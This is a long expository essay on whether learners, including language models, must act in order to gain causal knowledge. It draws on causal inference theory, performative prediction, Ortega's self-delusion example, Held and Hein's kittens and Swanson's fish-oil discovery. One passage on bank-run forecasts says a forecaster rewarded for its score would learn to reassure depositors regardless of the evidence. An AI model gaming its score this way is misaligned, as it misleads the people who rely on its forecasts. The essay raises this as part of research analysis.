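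Nature doesn't pick causal models at random, so our world might be one of the exceptions. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) define "negligible" without using a measure and prove that the exceptions form a *meager* set. A set is meager if it is the union of a sequence of sets, each so thin that every region of the space has a smaller region that contains none of its points. In their framework, a hypothesis that data could verify must fill some region of the space, and a meager set fills none. So if our world were an exception, nobody could verify this statistically. Nor could anyone statistically verify an assumption strong enough to permit the inference in general.

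Their theorem is about the step from experiments to layer 3, and it holds even if we know the order in time of all the variables. Ibeling and Icard report that the step from observation to experiments is worse, because observation alone *never* determines the model unless we rule out hidden common causes. In the lamp example, whatever the watcher records, X was either on or off in each minute, and a hidden factor could have made Y do anything in that minute if X had been different.

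A more powerful learner doesn't get around this. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) showed that a causal model built from neural networks can exactly reproduce any causal model in all three layers: observations, interventions and counterfactuals. But many such networks match the same observations and predict different results for experiments, so learning to match the observations doesn't identify the right one. Bengio, who later proposed Scientist AI, co-wrote the paper.

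### How much can be missing

In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) measured how much information about interventions can be missing from observations. In one of his constructions, a panel of 21 lamps has a master lamp, a top row of ten and a bottom row of ten. All 21 are on together half the time and off together the other half, and a watcher could never record anything more than that. Each top lamp may or may not be wired to each bottom lamp, which makes 100 possible wires. If someone switches a top lamp off, the bottom lamps it feeds go off too, while the others keep following the master lamp.

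So 2¹⁰⁰ different panels look identical to a learner that only watches. Describing what interventions would do takes about 100 bits, and observation supplies none of them. With *n* lamps, the missing information grows in proportion to *n*². If every panel is equally likely, this learner has at most a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of predicting all the experiments correctly, however long it watches. A learner that can intervene needs only ten experiments, one for each top lamp, each repeated often enough to learn the probabilities.

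Emadi designed this panel as a worst case, and few real systems have parts that agree perfectly. But the example shows that a short and complete description of what we see can leave out almost everything about how a system works, not just a few doubtful causal arrows.

Emadi also gives an example that shows a limit on what acting can achieve. Suppose there are two lamps, X and Y, each with its own coin, and X follows its coin. In one panel, Y follows its coin too. In a second panel, Y follows its coin when X is off and does the opposite when X is on. In both panels, Y is on half the time whatever anyone does to X, so no experiment on the lamps can tell the panels apart. But whether Y would have been on a minute ago if X had been off depends on which panel is correct. Some causal claims therefore stay open even for somebody who can run every experiment. This doesn't contradict step 3, which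 holds only that action is necessary for verification.

### When observation is enough

The theorem applies to learners that have lower-layer data and nothing else. In practice, researchers usually know or assume something about how their data came about, and this can be enough to answer higher-layer questions.

One helpful thing to know is the causal diagram, which shows which variables directly affect which others. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, worked out exactly which causal questions a given diagram lets us answer from lower-layer data. The simplest method is adjustment. If a recorded variable *Z* accounts for all the association between *X* and *Y* that isn't due to the effect of *X*, then

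*P*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) *P*(*z*)

where the sum is over the values of *Z*. In other words, we look at each group separately and then weight the groups by their share of the whole population, instead of their share of the people who happened to receive *x*.

This works for the imaginary drug, with blood pressure as *Z*. Patients with high blood pressure make up 23.75% of the population, and all of those who take the drug survive. Among the other patients, only about 1.6% of those who take it survive. The formula gives 1 × 0.2375 + 0.016 × 0.7625 ≈ 0.25, which matches the survival rate if doctors had given the drug to everyone. Someone could have discovered from the hospital's records that the drug was dangerous. Similarly, a watcher who could see the hidden coin could adjust for it and find that switching X on has no effect on Y.

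Adjusting for blood pressure requires each blood pressure group to include some people who took the drug and some who didn't, which the records can confirm. It also requires that nothing except blood pressure affects both who gets the drug and who survives, which the records can't confirm. If doctors also considered how healthy patients looked, and nobody wrote this down, the records could contain the same figures even if the drug had a different effect. Observation can contradict a causal diagram, for example by revealing a connection between two variables that should be unrelated, but it can't establish that there is no hidden common cause.

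A different exception depends on the shape of the random variation. Suppose two dials replace the lamps. Dial X shows a random number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely, and dial Y shows X plus another random number of the same kind. When Y shows 2, its maximum, X must be at 1. When Y shows 0, X could be anywhere from −1 to 1. So our uncertainty about X depends on what Y shows. This couldn't happen if X were a multiple of Y plus independent noise, so a watcher can conclude that X drives Y. Researchers call systems like this linear non-Gaussian acyclic models, or LiNGAM. The method fails for Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, because our uncertainty about each dial is then the same whatever the other shows.

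LiNGAM assumes that effects are linear, that the noise is independent and not Gaussian, and that there are no loops or hidden common causes. An observer can check some of these assumptions. Gaussian noise is fairly easy to recognise, and if neither causal direction fits the readings, at least one assumption is wrong. But suppose X exactly copies a hidden dial, and Y shows the hidden dial plus noise. The readings would be the same as if X caused Y, yet turning X by hand would do nothing to Y. Observation therefore can't check the assumption that matters most here, that there are no hidden common causes.

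Natural experiments are the third exception. Suppose lightning sometimes sends a surge through the panel and switches X on. A watcher who knows when this happens can compare Y in those minutes with Y in others. Snow's comparison of two London water companies worked in much the same way. Such comparisons assume that whatever set the variable could affect the outcome only through that variable and had no connection with the outcome's other causes. This would be false if the surge also reached Y, or if lightning affected the coin. A watcher can look for such connections only among the things somebody has recorded.

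An experimenter makes a similar assumption, since someone who opens the panel to switch X on might knock a wire that leads to Y. But intervening makes the necessary assumptions easier to defend. A researcher who lets a coin toss decide which patients get a drug knows that the coin has no connection with their health, whereas someone who relies on a natural experiment has to argue that whatever decided who got the drug was also unrelated to health.

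These exceptions fit the cautious version of step 3, which allows causal assumptions to replace actions. A defender seems right to reply that if knowledge requires verification, the assumptions need verifying too, and that watching the same system for longer won't verify them. People usually defend such assumptions with what they have learned from earlier interventions or from someone who knows the system. For example, we could ask doctors how they choose patients, or ask an electrician how the panel is wired.

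### Why text is not purely observational

A text-trained model learns passively, but this doesn't mean it has only layer-1 data. Whether data are layer 1 depends on how they came about, not on how the learner got them. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore doesn't support the argument, sometimes made, that such a model can't know the effects of interventions because it learns passively.

Suppose there are two notebooks beside the panel. One lists what the lamps did each minute. In the other, the electrician has written that she held X on for 100 minutes and that Y was on in 52 of them. Someone who has never touched the panel can read the second notebook and work out that Y should have been on in about 80 of those minutes if X drove Y. The electrician's result is about 300 million times as likely if switching X on has no effect on Y as if X drives Y. The reader has learned the answer to a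 layer-2 question passively, just as Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned from recordings of an expert's interventions.

Medical journals, repair manuals and cookbooks are full of reports like the electrician's. Pearl's warning about deep-learning systems allows for such reports. Xia and colleagues quote him as saying that these systems will never answer questions about interventions "as long as they use only rung-one data" and have no causal model. ("Rung" is another word for layer.) Emadi similarly notes that his result about passive learners doesn't directly apply to tests that give a language model a causal graph or a story, because the graph or story contains extra information.

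Text can also describe how a cause produces its effect. If the electrician had drawn a wiring diagram, the reader could work out what switching X on would do even if nobody had tried it. Similarly, a model that has read how a drug acts on a protein, and what the protein does in the body, might correctly predict the result of a trial that nobody has run.

Text has disadvantages as a source of causal knowledge. Writers don't label whether a claim describes a correlation or the effect of an intervention. "People who drink a little wine live longer" could summarise a randomised trial, a survey, or a survey whose author thought it was as good as a trial. A learner has to work out which from the context and trust the writer. It might also read many more surveys than trials.

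The theorem still applies wherever nobody has intervened and nobody knows the diagram. A model could read a thousand notebooks like the watcher's and still not know how the panel works. The same limit applies to a new drug whose mechanism is unknown and that nobody has tried on anything similar to a person. This limit comes from what the records contain, so it applies equally to a human scientist who has read the same records and has no laboratory. The theorem therefore supports the claim that somebody or something has to intervene if nobody can supply the missing assumptions, but it doesn't support step 4, because it doesn't depend on who performs the intervention.

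### How many tests a learner can save by choosing them

A better argument for letting learners run their own tests is Branwen's, that they may need far fewer of them.

Suppose X has a dimmer with 1,024 settings. Y comes on at one of them and stays on at every higher setting. A learner that can choose the settings can find this threshold in ten tests by halving the range each time, as with the melting point. If the settings come at random, the learner usually has to wait until it has seen both the threshold and the setting just below it, which takes 1,536 tests on average.

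The difference is smaller if a rough answer will do. In *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, a survey, Servedio (2025) gives a general formula for the number of random examples that is enough to learn a rule:

*m* = (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))

Here |*H*| is the number of rules the learner considers possible, ε is the largest acceptable error rate on future examples, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing that target. With 1,024 possible thresholds, a learner needs at most about 10 × (6.9 + 3.0) ≈ 100 random examples to be 95% sure of getting at least 90% of future cases right.

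Well-chosen experiments can also identify many causes and effects at once. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, proved that log₂(*N*) + 1 experiments, with the logarithm rounded down to a whole number, are enough to find all the causal relations among *N* variables, and that in the worst case fewer are not enough. For 16 variables, this gives five experiments, one of which consists of observing without intervening.

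For example, 16 lamps can be numbered from 0 to 15 in binary, as 0000 to 1111. In the first experiment, the electrician sets every lamp whose first digit is 1 at random, independently of the others, and leaves the rest alone. The next three experiments do the same with the second, third and fourth digits. Any two lamps' numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one lamp of the pair and not the other, which shows whether the randomised lamp affects the other. But the electrician sets lamp 1111 in all four experiments, so she never sees whether another lamp affects it. She finds this out in the fifth experiment, when she leaves every lamp alone.

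If she could randomise only one lamp per experiment, she would need up to 15 experiments. Both figures assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases she sees. They also assume that she can tell exactly which variables are independent in each experiment, which in practice could take many repetitions, and that variables are independent only when the diagram implies it. The assumption about hidden causes is important, since it excludes the hidden coin and so lets the formula give just two experiments for two lamps, watching and randomising X. Emadi's count of ten experiments for 21 lamps isn't directly comparable, because he counts each fixed combination of settings as a separate experiment, whereas a randomised experiment runs through many combinations.

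In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) edited images to test what image-recognition networks were responding to. They trained the networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited individual digits, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels in 26% of cases, exactly the rate at which hue-based labels differed from shape-based ones. More images of the original kind could not have revealed this disagreement.

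Their method starts with a list of possible explanations of what a network is doing. It chooses an edit for which the remaining explanations give different predictions, discards those whose predictions fail, and repeats until no allowed edit would separate the rest. This took 13.6 edits per image on average. The result is only trustworthy if the true explanation was on the list. In one set of tests, where networks bypassed a part that every listed explanation relied on, twenty further random edits refuted 69% of the conclusions about that part. Choosing tests for which our theories give different predictions is efficient, but it can leave us with the best of several wrong theories, so it seems wise to add a few tests chosen independently of those theories.

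### When the information is there but hard to use

A learner can also have enough examples and be unable to use them. Suppose a lamp depends on ten of 1,000 switches, and we don't know which ten or how. By Servedio's formula, about 77,000 random examples contain enough information to be 95% sure of a rule that is right 99% of the time. But there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten switches, and Servedio reported that no known method beats a brute-force search through such choices if the examples can come from any distribution. A learner that can set the switches only needs two settings that give different results. It can change half of the switches that differ between them, see whether the lamp changes, and keep halving until it finds one relevant switch, which takes about ten tests.

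The contrast is greater for finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states. It moves between states as it reads a sequence of symbols, then accepts or rejects the sequence, as a keypad lock does with a code. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published an algorithm that learns any such machine by choosing sequences to try. The algorithm treats two sequences as leading to different states if adding the same symbols to both makes the machine accept one and reject the other. Once it has a complete guess, it submits the guess to be checked and receives a counterexample if the guess is wrong. Testing the guess on random sequences is a good substitute for this check. The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples.

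Learning the same machines from given examples appears infeasible. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, showed that no efficient algorithm can use uniformly random examples to predict an unknown automaton's answers even slightly better than guessing. Their proof assumes that certain very simple programs can stretch a short random string into a much longer one that no efficient program can tell from a random one. This assumption is plausible but unproved, and some unproved assumption is unavoidable because an efficient algorithm would exist if P were equal to NP.

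This result is about computing time. A long enough list of random examples contains the information needed to identify the automaton, and a computer with unlimited time could find it by trying every automaton up to a given size. With the lamps, no amount of computing time would help a passive learner. Here, a passive learner can also avoid the difficulty by using someone else's results. If somebody runs Angluin's algorithm on a lock and publishes every sequence with its result, a reader can reconstruct the machine as easily as the person who chose the sequences.

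Choosing its own tests doesn't always give an agent much advantage over a reader, however. Cryptographers believe that there are pseudorandom functions, which are quick to compute with a key but whose outputs look random to anyone without it. Nobody without the key can efficiently learn to predict such a function, even by choosing the inputs, because predictable outputs would not look random. Servedio also describes a result by Angluin and Michael Kharitonov about rules of the form "this and this, or that and that". Under a plausible assumption, an efficient learner either can learn these rules from random examples alone or can't learn them even by making its own queries.

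A question that takes one learner a long time to answer can be impossible for another who has only a fixed record. Somebody who keeps receiving random dimmer settings will eventually find the threshold. But suppose a notebook contains 200 settings, and Y was off at 310 and on at 325, with nothing recorded in between. The threshold could be at any of fifteen settings, and reasoning alone can't show which. A reader could easily choose the next setting to try, but somebody would still have to try it at the panel.

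## Whether a learner can know its own effects without acting

Predictions about the locked panel will not change its wiring, but a forecast of a bank run can help cause one, because depositors who read it may rush to withdraw their money. To get such a forecast right, the forecaster has to know how publishing it will affect depositors. Step 4 looks most defensible here, since other people's experiments may reveal little about the effects of this particular learner's predictions.

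### A forecast that changes its outcome

Suppose that 20% of banks of a certain kind suffer a run each year when nobody publishes forecasts. A newspaper then starts to print, for each of these banks, a probability *q* that it will suffer a run. Readers react, and the actual probability becomes

0.2 + 0.5*q*

A forecaster who relies on the old records will publish 0.2. That raises the chance of a run to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so the forecast is wrong. Publishing 0.3 makes the chance 0.35, and publishing 0.35 makes it 0.375. A published forecast *q* is accurate only if *q* = 0.2 + 0.5*q*, which gives *q* = 0.4.

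The old records can't show how a forecast affects the chance of a run, however many years they cover. If readers ignored forecasts, the 0.5 in the formula would be 0 and the right forecast would be 0.2. If the number were 0.7, the right forecast would be about 0.67. The records would look the same in every case, because nobody was publishing forecasts at the time. They show how often runs happen without a forecast, but the forecaster needs to know P(run | do(forecast = *q*)), the probability of a run if the forecast *q* is published.

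However, a learner that is given the 0.5 can solve the equation and get 0.4 without publishing anything. The 0.5 might come from another newspaper's records or from a survey of how depositors say they would react.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank decides that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper assumes that people making predictions generally don't know how strong such effects are. The usual response is to retrain by publishing a prediction, collecting the new outcomes and fitting the model again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions and the measure of error meets certain conditions. In the bank example, each round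 halves the forecast's distance from 0.4, so five rounds take it from 0.2 to about 0.39.

Retraining is a way of learning by acting, and it can fail even when the right forecast can be calculated. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, some predictions make themselves false. Suppose drivers avoid a road when they hear that it will be busy, so that if the published chance of a jam is *q*, the actual chance is 0.9 − *q*. A forecaster who publishes 0.9 will see no jams and switch to 0. Jams will then occur 90% of the time, so the forecaster will return to 0.9, and the cycle will repeat forever. Someone who knows the formula can immediately calculate that a forecast of 0.45 will be accurate.

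A forecast that comes true may get a worse score than one that doesn't. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. For the bank forecasts, the average error is 0.2 + 0.1*q*. The true forecast, 0.4, has an error of 0.24, but publishing 0 has an error of only 0.2, although a fifth of the banks would still suffer runs. If the strength of readers' reactions were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the only forecast to come true would be 0.5, and it would have the highest average error of any forecast. Retraining would still lead to that forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes the general problem, in which methods that look for stable predictions end up at the worst one. A forecaster rewarded for its score would learn to reassure depositors regardless of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues hope to prevent this sort of behaviour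 by training their Predictor without regard to the effects of its answers.

A forecaster doesn't learn its own effects just by publishing. If it publishes 0.4 every year and 40% of the banks suffer runs, its record looks perfect, even if 40% would have suffered runs anyway. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose own data can't refute the claim that it is the best. To discover the 0.5, the forecaster would have to vary its forecasts, and not just in response to the evidence. If it published higher numbers for banks that already looked weak, runs would be more common after higher forecasts even if nobody read the forecasts.

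Perhaps nobody has measured the 0.5, and figures from other newspapers don't apply because readers trust this one more. Somebody then has to publish forecasts to find out, but the learner doesn't have to choose them. An editor could print random numbers under the forecaster's name for a year and let the forecaster read about the results, though this would be reckless because high numbers would cause real runs. So if nobody knows a learner's effects or can work them out from existing knowledge, someone has to intervene on the learner's *outputs*. The bank example gives step 4 no stronger support than this.

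### Mistaking one's own choices for evidence

A system that learns by watching and then begins to act can make a different mistake about itself, which Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the earlier ones, learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is. While the model is only watching, it correctly gives each box a probability of 50% before the expert chooses. Once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize, because the expert never opens the wrong box.

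Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it will assign a 100% probability to the prize being in box 1, although the correct probability is still 50%. It would have made the same error about box 2 if it had picked that.

The correction is to stop counting the choice as evidence. Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* what the model sees afterwards. With "∝" meaning "is proportional to", the two calculations are

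mistaken: *P*(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ *P*(θ) × *P*(*a* | θ) × *P*(*o* | θ, *a*)

correct: *P*(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ *P*(θ) × *P*(*o* | θ, *a*)

The term that disappears, *P*(*a* | θ), is the probability that the expert would choose *a* if θ were the case. It provides information about θ only if whoever chose *a* knew something about θ.

The mistake can make a model treat a loss as evidence that it chose well. Ortega and colleagues also used a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The mistaken calculation gives a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 to arm 3 being the best, and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 to each of the others. This raises the probability that arm 3 is the best from 1/5 to 1/3, whereas the correct calculation lowers it to 1/13. In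 one uncorrected run, the model pulled the same bad arm for the last 18 of 20 rounds and won only five times in all. The model got stuck on a bad arm in two of the three uncorrected runs, but ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three corrected runs.

A language model is in a similar position when it writes. Much of its training text comes from people who knew things they didn't mention. If the model guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, it may continue as though the sentence came from someone who had seen the menu. Ortega and colleagues expect this to matter little when the rest of the conversation reveals plenty about the hidden facts, and much more when it doesn't. They also warn that a model that learns from its own earlier output will only confirm its errors.

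They conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". This does not support step 4, because the correction is a calculation. To do it, a learner needs to know which choices were its own and how the variables affect each other, and somebody could tell it both.

Training a model to make the correction is harder. In the method Ortega and colleagues propose, the learner makes its own choices while an expert reveals what they would have done at each step. The learner is scored on the probability it gave to the expert's choice. The learner therefore has to act during training. Ortega and colleagues had no general method for learning from recordings alone, and more recordings wouldn't help, because the expert's choices would still reflect knowledge that the recordings leave out.

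A later result suggests that this obstacle is less general. Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned to act from recordings alone. Their expert had no hidden knowledge of each new system, so the recordings contained everything its choices depended on. A passive learner can therefore learn a good strategy if it sees what the expert saw. Training by trial and error should also reduce the problem, because the model then learns from its own choices, which reflect no hidden knowledge.

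People seem to need no special training to draw different conclusions from actions they choose and actions they observe. If we see a neighbour leave home with an umbrella, we may suspect that she has heard a forecast of rain, but picking up our own umbrella at random doesn't make us expect rain. In *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, Hagmayer and Sloman argue that people generally think about their choices this way, and report four supporting experiments.

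In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026), neural networks disturbed their own components, recorded how their performance changed, and learned to predict the effects of disturbances they hadn't tried. Increasing the number of experiments on pairs of components from 4 to 56 cut the average prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. In a separate comparison, shuffling the records so that results no longer matched their experiments raised the error from 0.0138 to 0.0740. However, choosing actions with these predictions did not work significantly better than a simpler method that used remembered results directly. The predictions depended on the results of interventions on the networks, but there is no obvious reason why they would have been worse if an engineer had disturbed the same components and supplied the same records.

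### The kittens in the carousel

Animals face the practical problem of learning the effects of their own movements. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment with ten pairs of kittens raised mostly in the dark. Each pair spent three hours a day in a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten could walk around. A bar and gears passed its movements to a small carriage that held the other kitten, so both saw much the same thing but only one produced the movement.

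Held and Hein then put each kitten on a narrow bridge between a shallow drop and an apparently deep one, with glass over both. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve of their trials, while the passive kittens chose it only about half the time. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens behaved normally too.

In a follow-up study, a kitten saw with one eye while moving itself and with the other while being carried. Later, it avoided the deep side when using the first eye but not when using the second. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) also describes Held's experiments on adults who wore prisms that shifted everything to one side. People who walked around learned to correct for the shift, but people who were pushed in a wheelchair did not. Neither did people who drove the wheelchair themselves, so people had to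 make the movement that needed correcting, not just control where they went.

Other researchers had trouble repeating some of these results. Several found that people adapted to the prisms about as well when moved by somebody else, and a few found adaptation with no movement at all. A later experiment on kittens tested whether the passive ones had been paying less attention. Some kittens that couldn't walk around watched toy cars racing on a track, and others could make their cart move by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to interest them did not. Held's explanation does not easily account for the success of the kittens watching toy cars, since only those with the carts had some control over their movement. Bermejo and colleagues report that researchers at the time came to think that moving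 oneself helps adaptation but is not essential.

It is also unclear what the passive kittens lacked. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* discusses the possibility that they saw depth normally but hadn't yet learned to connect what they saw with commands to their legs. They could probably have learned that in two days.

The two kittens saw similar stripes but did not receive the same information. The active kitten also had a record of its own movements, so it could learn what each step did to the view. The passive kitten saw the view change but had no record of the movements that changed it. Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned passively from a record of both actions and results. The carousel experiment is therefore better evidence that a learner needs to know which actions preceded which results than that it must have performed them.

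A body does add a difficulty, because one kitten can't easily use another's record of commands to its muscles. Javed's example of saying "Paris" involves the same difficulty. Skills like these probably provide the best case for step 4, since the learner's own body is part of what it has to learn about and nobody else has measured that body.

### People who choose tests and people who watch

Studies of people can match the information more closely by letting one person experiment and showing another a recording. *Intuitive experimentation in the physical world* (Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2018) used a simulated table with four sliding pucks. Some pucks attracted or repelled each other, and some were heavier than others. In one experiment, 64 people had to work out which of two labelled pucks was heavier, if either was, and what force acted between them. One group could drag the pucks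 with a mouse, a second watched recordings of the first group, including the mouse's position, and a third watched pucks that nobody touched. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Role | Correct about mass | Correct about force |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the pucks | 58% | 73% |
| Watched a recording of someone moving them | 45% | 63% |
| Watched pucks that nobody touched | 46% | 61% |

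Interventions produced useful data in an experiment by Bramley and colleagues with on-screen pucks. Pucks that repel each other rarely come close on their own, and people who watched untouched pucks recognised repulsion only 53% of the time. People who could push the pucks together with a mouse recognised it 90% of the time. But people who watched recordings of these interventions did hardly better overall than those who watched untouched pucks. One likely reason is that a heavy puck lags behind the mouse when someone shakes it, and the person moving the mouse notices this more easily because they know where it is about to go. Controlling the pucks was better than watching a recording only in some contexts.

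Intentions seem to matter more than the physical action. In other experiments on learning about causes, people learned less when researchers told them which interventions to make than when they chose for themselves. People who watched someone else also did better when they could more easily follow the reasons for that person's choices.

In *Do it yourself*, Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025) did not let children choose what to test. They asked 95 children aged five to seven which of two objects would push up the water level more. Half the children made their own predictions before seeing the result. The others saw predictions that supposedly came from another child. The researchers had actually calculated what an ideal learner with roughly the watching child's initial beliefs would predict, so the watchers rarely saw a guess that would have seemed strange.

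Children who made their own predictions improved from 45% to 91% on the main test, and those who watched improved from 41% to 81%. On a harder test with new kinds of question, they scored 75% and 67% respectively. The children who made predictions had higher final scores, but the difference in improvement was too small to rule out chance, perhaps because many children were close to the maximum. Neither group influenced what happened in the water, so if predicting helped, it did so by changing how the children thought about the result.

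Choosing helps more with some problems than with others. Markant and Gureckis, in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, compared people who chose examples of a category with people who saw the same examples in the same order. The structure of the category partly determined which group did better. This fits Samiei and colleagues' finding that choosing helped their machine most under the more difficult rule.

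These experiments give good reasons to let students, and perhaps some machines, make and test their own predictions. They support step 4 less strongly, because the watchers learned too, and the children who watched doubled their scores. Someone who misses something in a recording can watch it again or ask the other person what they were trying to find out, but neither helps if the two pucks never come close, because the information isn't there.

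### What successful agents must contain

Two mathematical results may seem to connect acting with knowledge more firmly. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes good decisions even after someone intervenes on its surroundings in many different ways. The paper proves that, except in finely balanced cases, anyone who knows what the agent would decide after each intervention can work out the causal model of everything that affects the agent's success. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the model will be slightly inaccurate.

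In the two-lamp example, we can infer an agent's causal model from its bets, even if the agent never states it. Suppose the agent must bet on whether lamp Y will be on. We tell it that somebody will force Y off with probability *r* and otherwise switch X on. If X drives Y, Y will be on with probability 0.8 × (1 − *r*). A good agent will bet on "on" until this falls below 0.5, which happens when *r* passes 0.375. If we see the agent change its bet there, we can calculate that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. An agent that thought X had no effect on Y would bet on "off" for any *r* above 0.

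Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a similar result in *General agents contain world models* (2025) for agents whose actions do affect their surroundings. The agent has to achieve a wide range of goals, including long sequences of smaller ones. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. Before making 100 pushes, the robot must choose whether its goal is to open the door on more than *k* of them or on *k* or fewer. As *k* increases, a good agent will switch from the first goal to the second at around 70, so we can work out the probability from its choices.

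In general, if the true probability is *P*, the error in the extracted probability is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where *n* is the greatest number of steps in the agent's goals and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For the door, with goals of up to 101 steps and an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best one, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. With 1,001 steps it is at most about 2. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its surroundings, that there are finitely many states, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities don't change.

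An agent that cares only about what happens immediately is an exception. It may push the door instead of kicking it because pushing works more often, but it would make the same choice whether kicking worked 10% or 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can always make the best choice without its choices revealing any of the probabilities.

These results imply that a system can't do well across so many conditions or goals by memorising what usually works, and has to contain information about what interventions do. But neither theorem requires the agent to have got that information by acting. Although both papers describe the agent as having "learned" a model, the proofs start from what the agent would choose. The 2025 result holds "regardless of the details of its training and architecture". The 2024 result covers only decisions that do not influence the surroundings,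 such as diagnosing an illness or labelling an image, so it applies to systems that merely predict and not to the bank forecaster.

Something must still supply the causal information that observation leaves out, but it need not be the agent. Richens and Everitt make the related point that some kinds of adaptation are possible only if the training data are enough to identify the causal relations. Suppose one robot learned about the door by pushing it a thousand times, and another read in a manual that a push opens it 70% of the time. If both could achieve the same range of goals equally well, the procedure would extract the probability from either robot with the same guarantee of accuracy, and no one could tell from the result which robot had done the pushing.

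## What text-trained systems have predicted and discovered

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a possible treatment for a disease without a laboratory or patients, by comparing articles that other people had written. The four-step argument implies that nobody can produce new verified knowledge about the world by reading alone, which is close to what Swanson tried to do. Language models have since learned from far more text than Swanson could have read, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about what they can do with it.

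### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

During an attack of Raynaud's syndrome, usually in the cold, the small blood vessels in the fingers tighten and the fingers turn white and numb. Medical articles had reported that patients' blood could be abnormally viscous, or thick. Others had reported that a fatty acid in fish oil could make blood less viscous. Swanson connected the two sets of articles and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

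Ten years later, Swanson and Smalheiser described the method in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* using three letters. A is a possible cause or treatment, C is a disease, and B is something that connects them, such as blood viscosity. One set of articles links A to B, and another links B to C. A case is most promising when neither set cites the other and no later article cites both, because then it is quite possible that nobody has noticed that A might affect C.

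Swanson and Smalheiser also wrote a program, ARROWSMITH, to help find more of these cases. The user starts with a disease, C, and either picks a possible A or asks the program for candidates. The program collects the titles of articles about A and about C from a medical database, which then held eight million records. It lists the words that both sets of titles share, ignoring about 5,000 uninformative words. A person reads the titles that contain the shared words and judges whether any of the connections makes sense. This step takes expertise, and Swanson and Smalheiser saw serious obstacles to automating it.

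Swanson and Smalheiser said they aimed to point out a link between A and C that might be worth investigating, not to "prove" it. This was wise, because such a chain can fail in at least two ways. Viscous blood is only associated with Raynaud's disease, so the disease might thicken the blood, and thinning it might then do nothing for the disease. Even if both links are causal, A may also affect C by another route. For example, there was already evidence that the drug indomethacin might protect people against Alzheimer's disease, but they found an indirect link suggesting that it could make patients' thinking worse. Nobody can tell from the two chains alone which effect is larger.

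### The trial of 1989

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a randomised, double-blind trial in which 32 patients each took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil for 12 weeks. The researchers cooled the patients' fingers and timed how long the blood flow took to stop.

After six weeks, the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group had risen from about 31 minutes to about 47. Fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, but not those with secondary Raynaud's, which results from another disease such as scleroderma.

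The evidence for fish oil was decent but not overwhelming. After treatment, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of 11 patients with primary Raynaud's who took fish oil, compared with one of nine who took olive oil. They reported a *p*-value of 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time. That seems too low, because if six of the 20 patients were going to improve whichever oil they took, at least five of the six would end up in the fish-oil group about 12% of the time. However, finger blood pressure in cold water also favoured fish oil.

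It isn't clear whether Swanson's paper prompted the trial. Swanson and Smalheiser called his inference a successful prediction and noted that the trial was published two years later, but they didn't claim credit for the trial. The trial's abstract doesn't mention Swanson and gives a different reason for trying fish oil, namely that its fatty acids help blood vessels respond when tissue is short of blood. Researchers rarely credit anyone in an abstract, so this is weak evidence, but those who ran the trial may well have had the idea independently.

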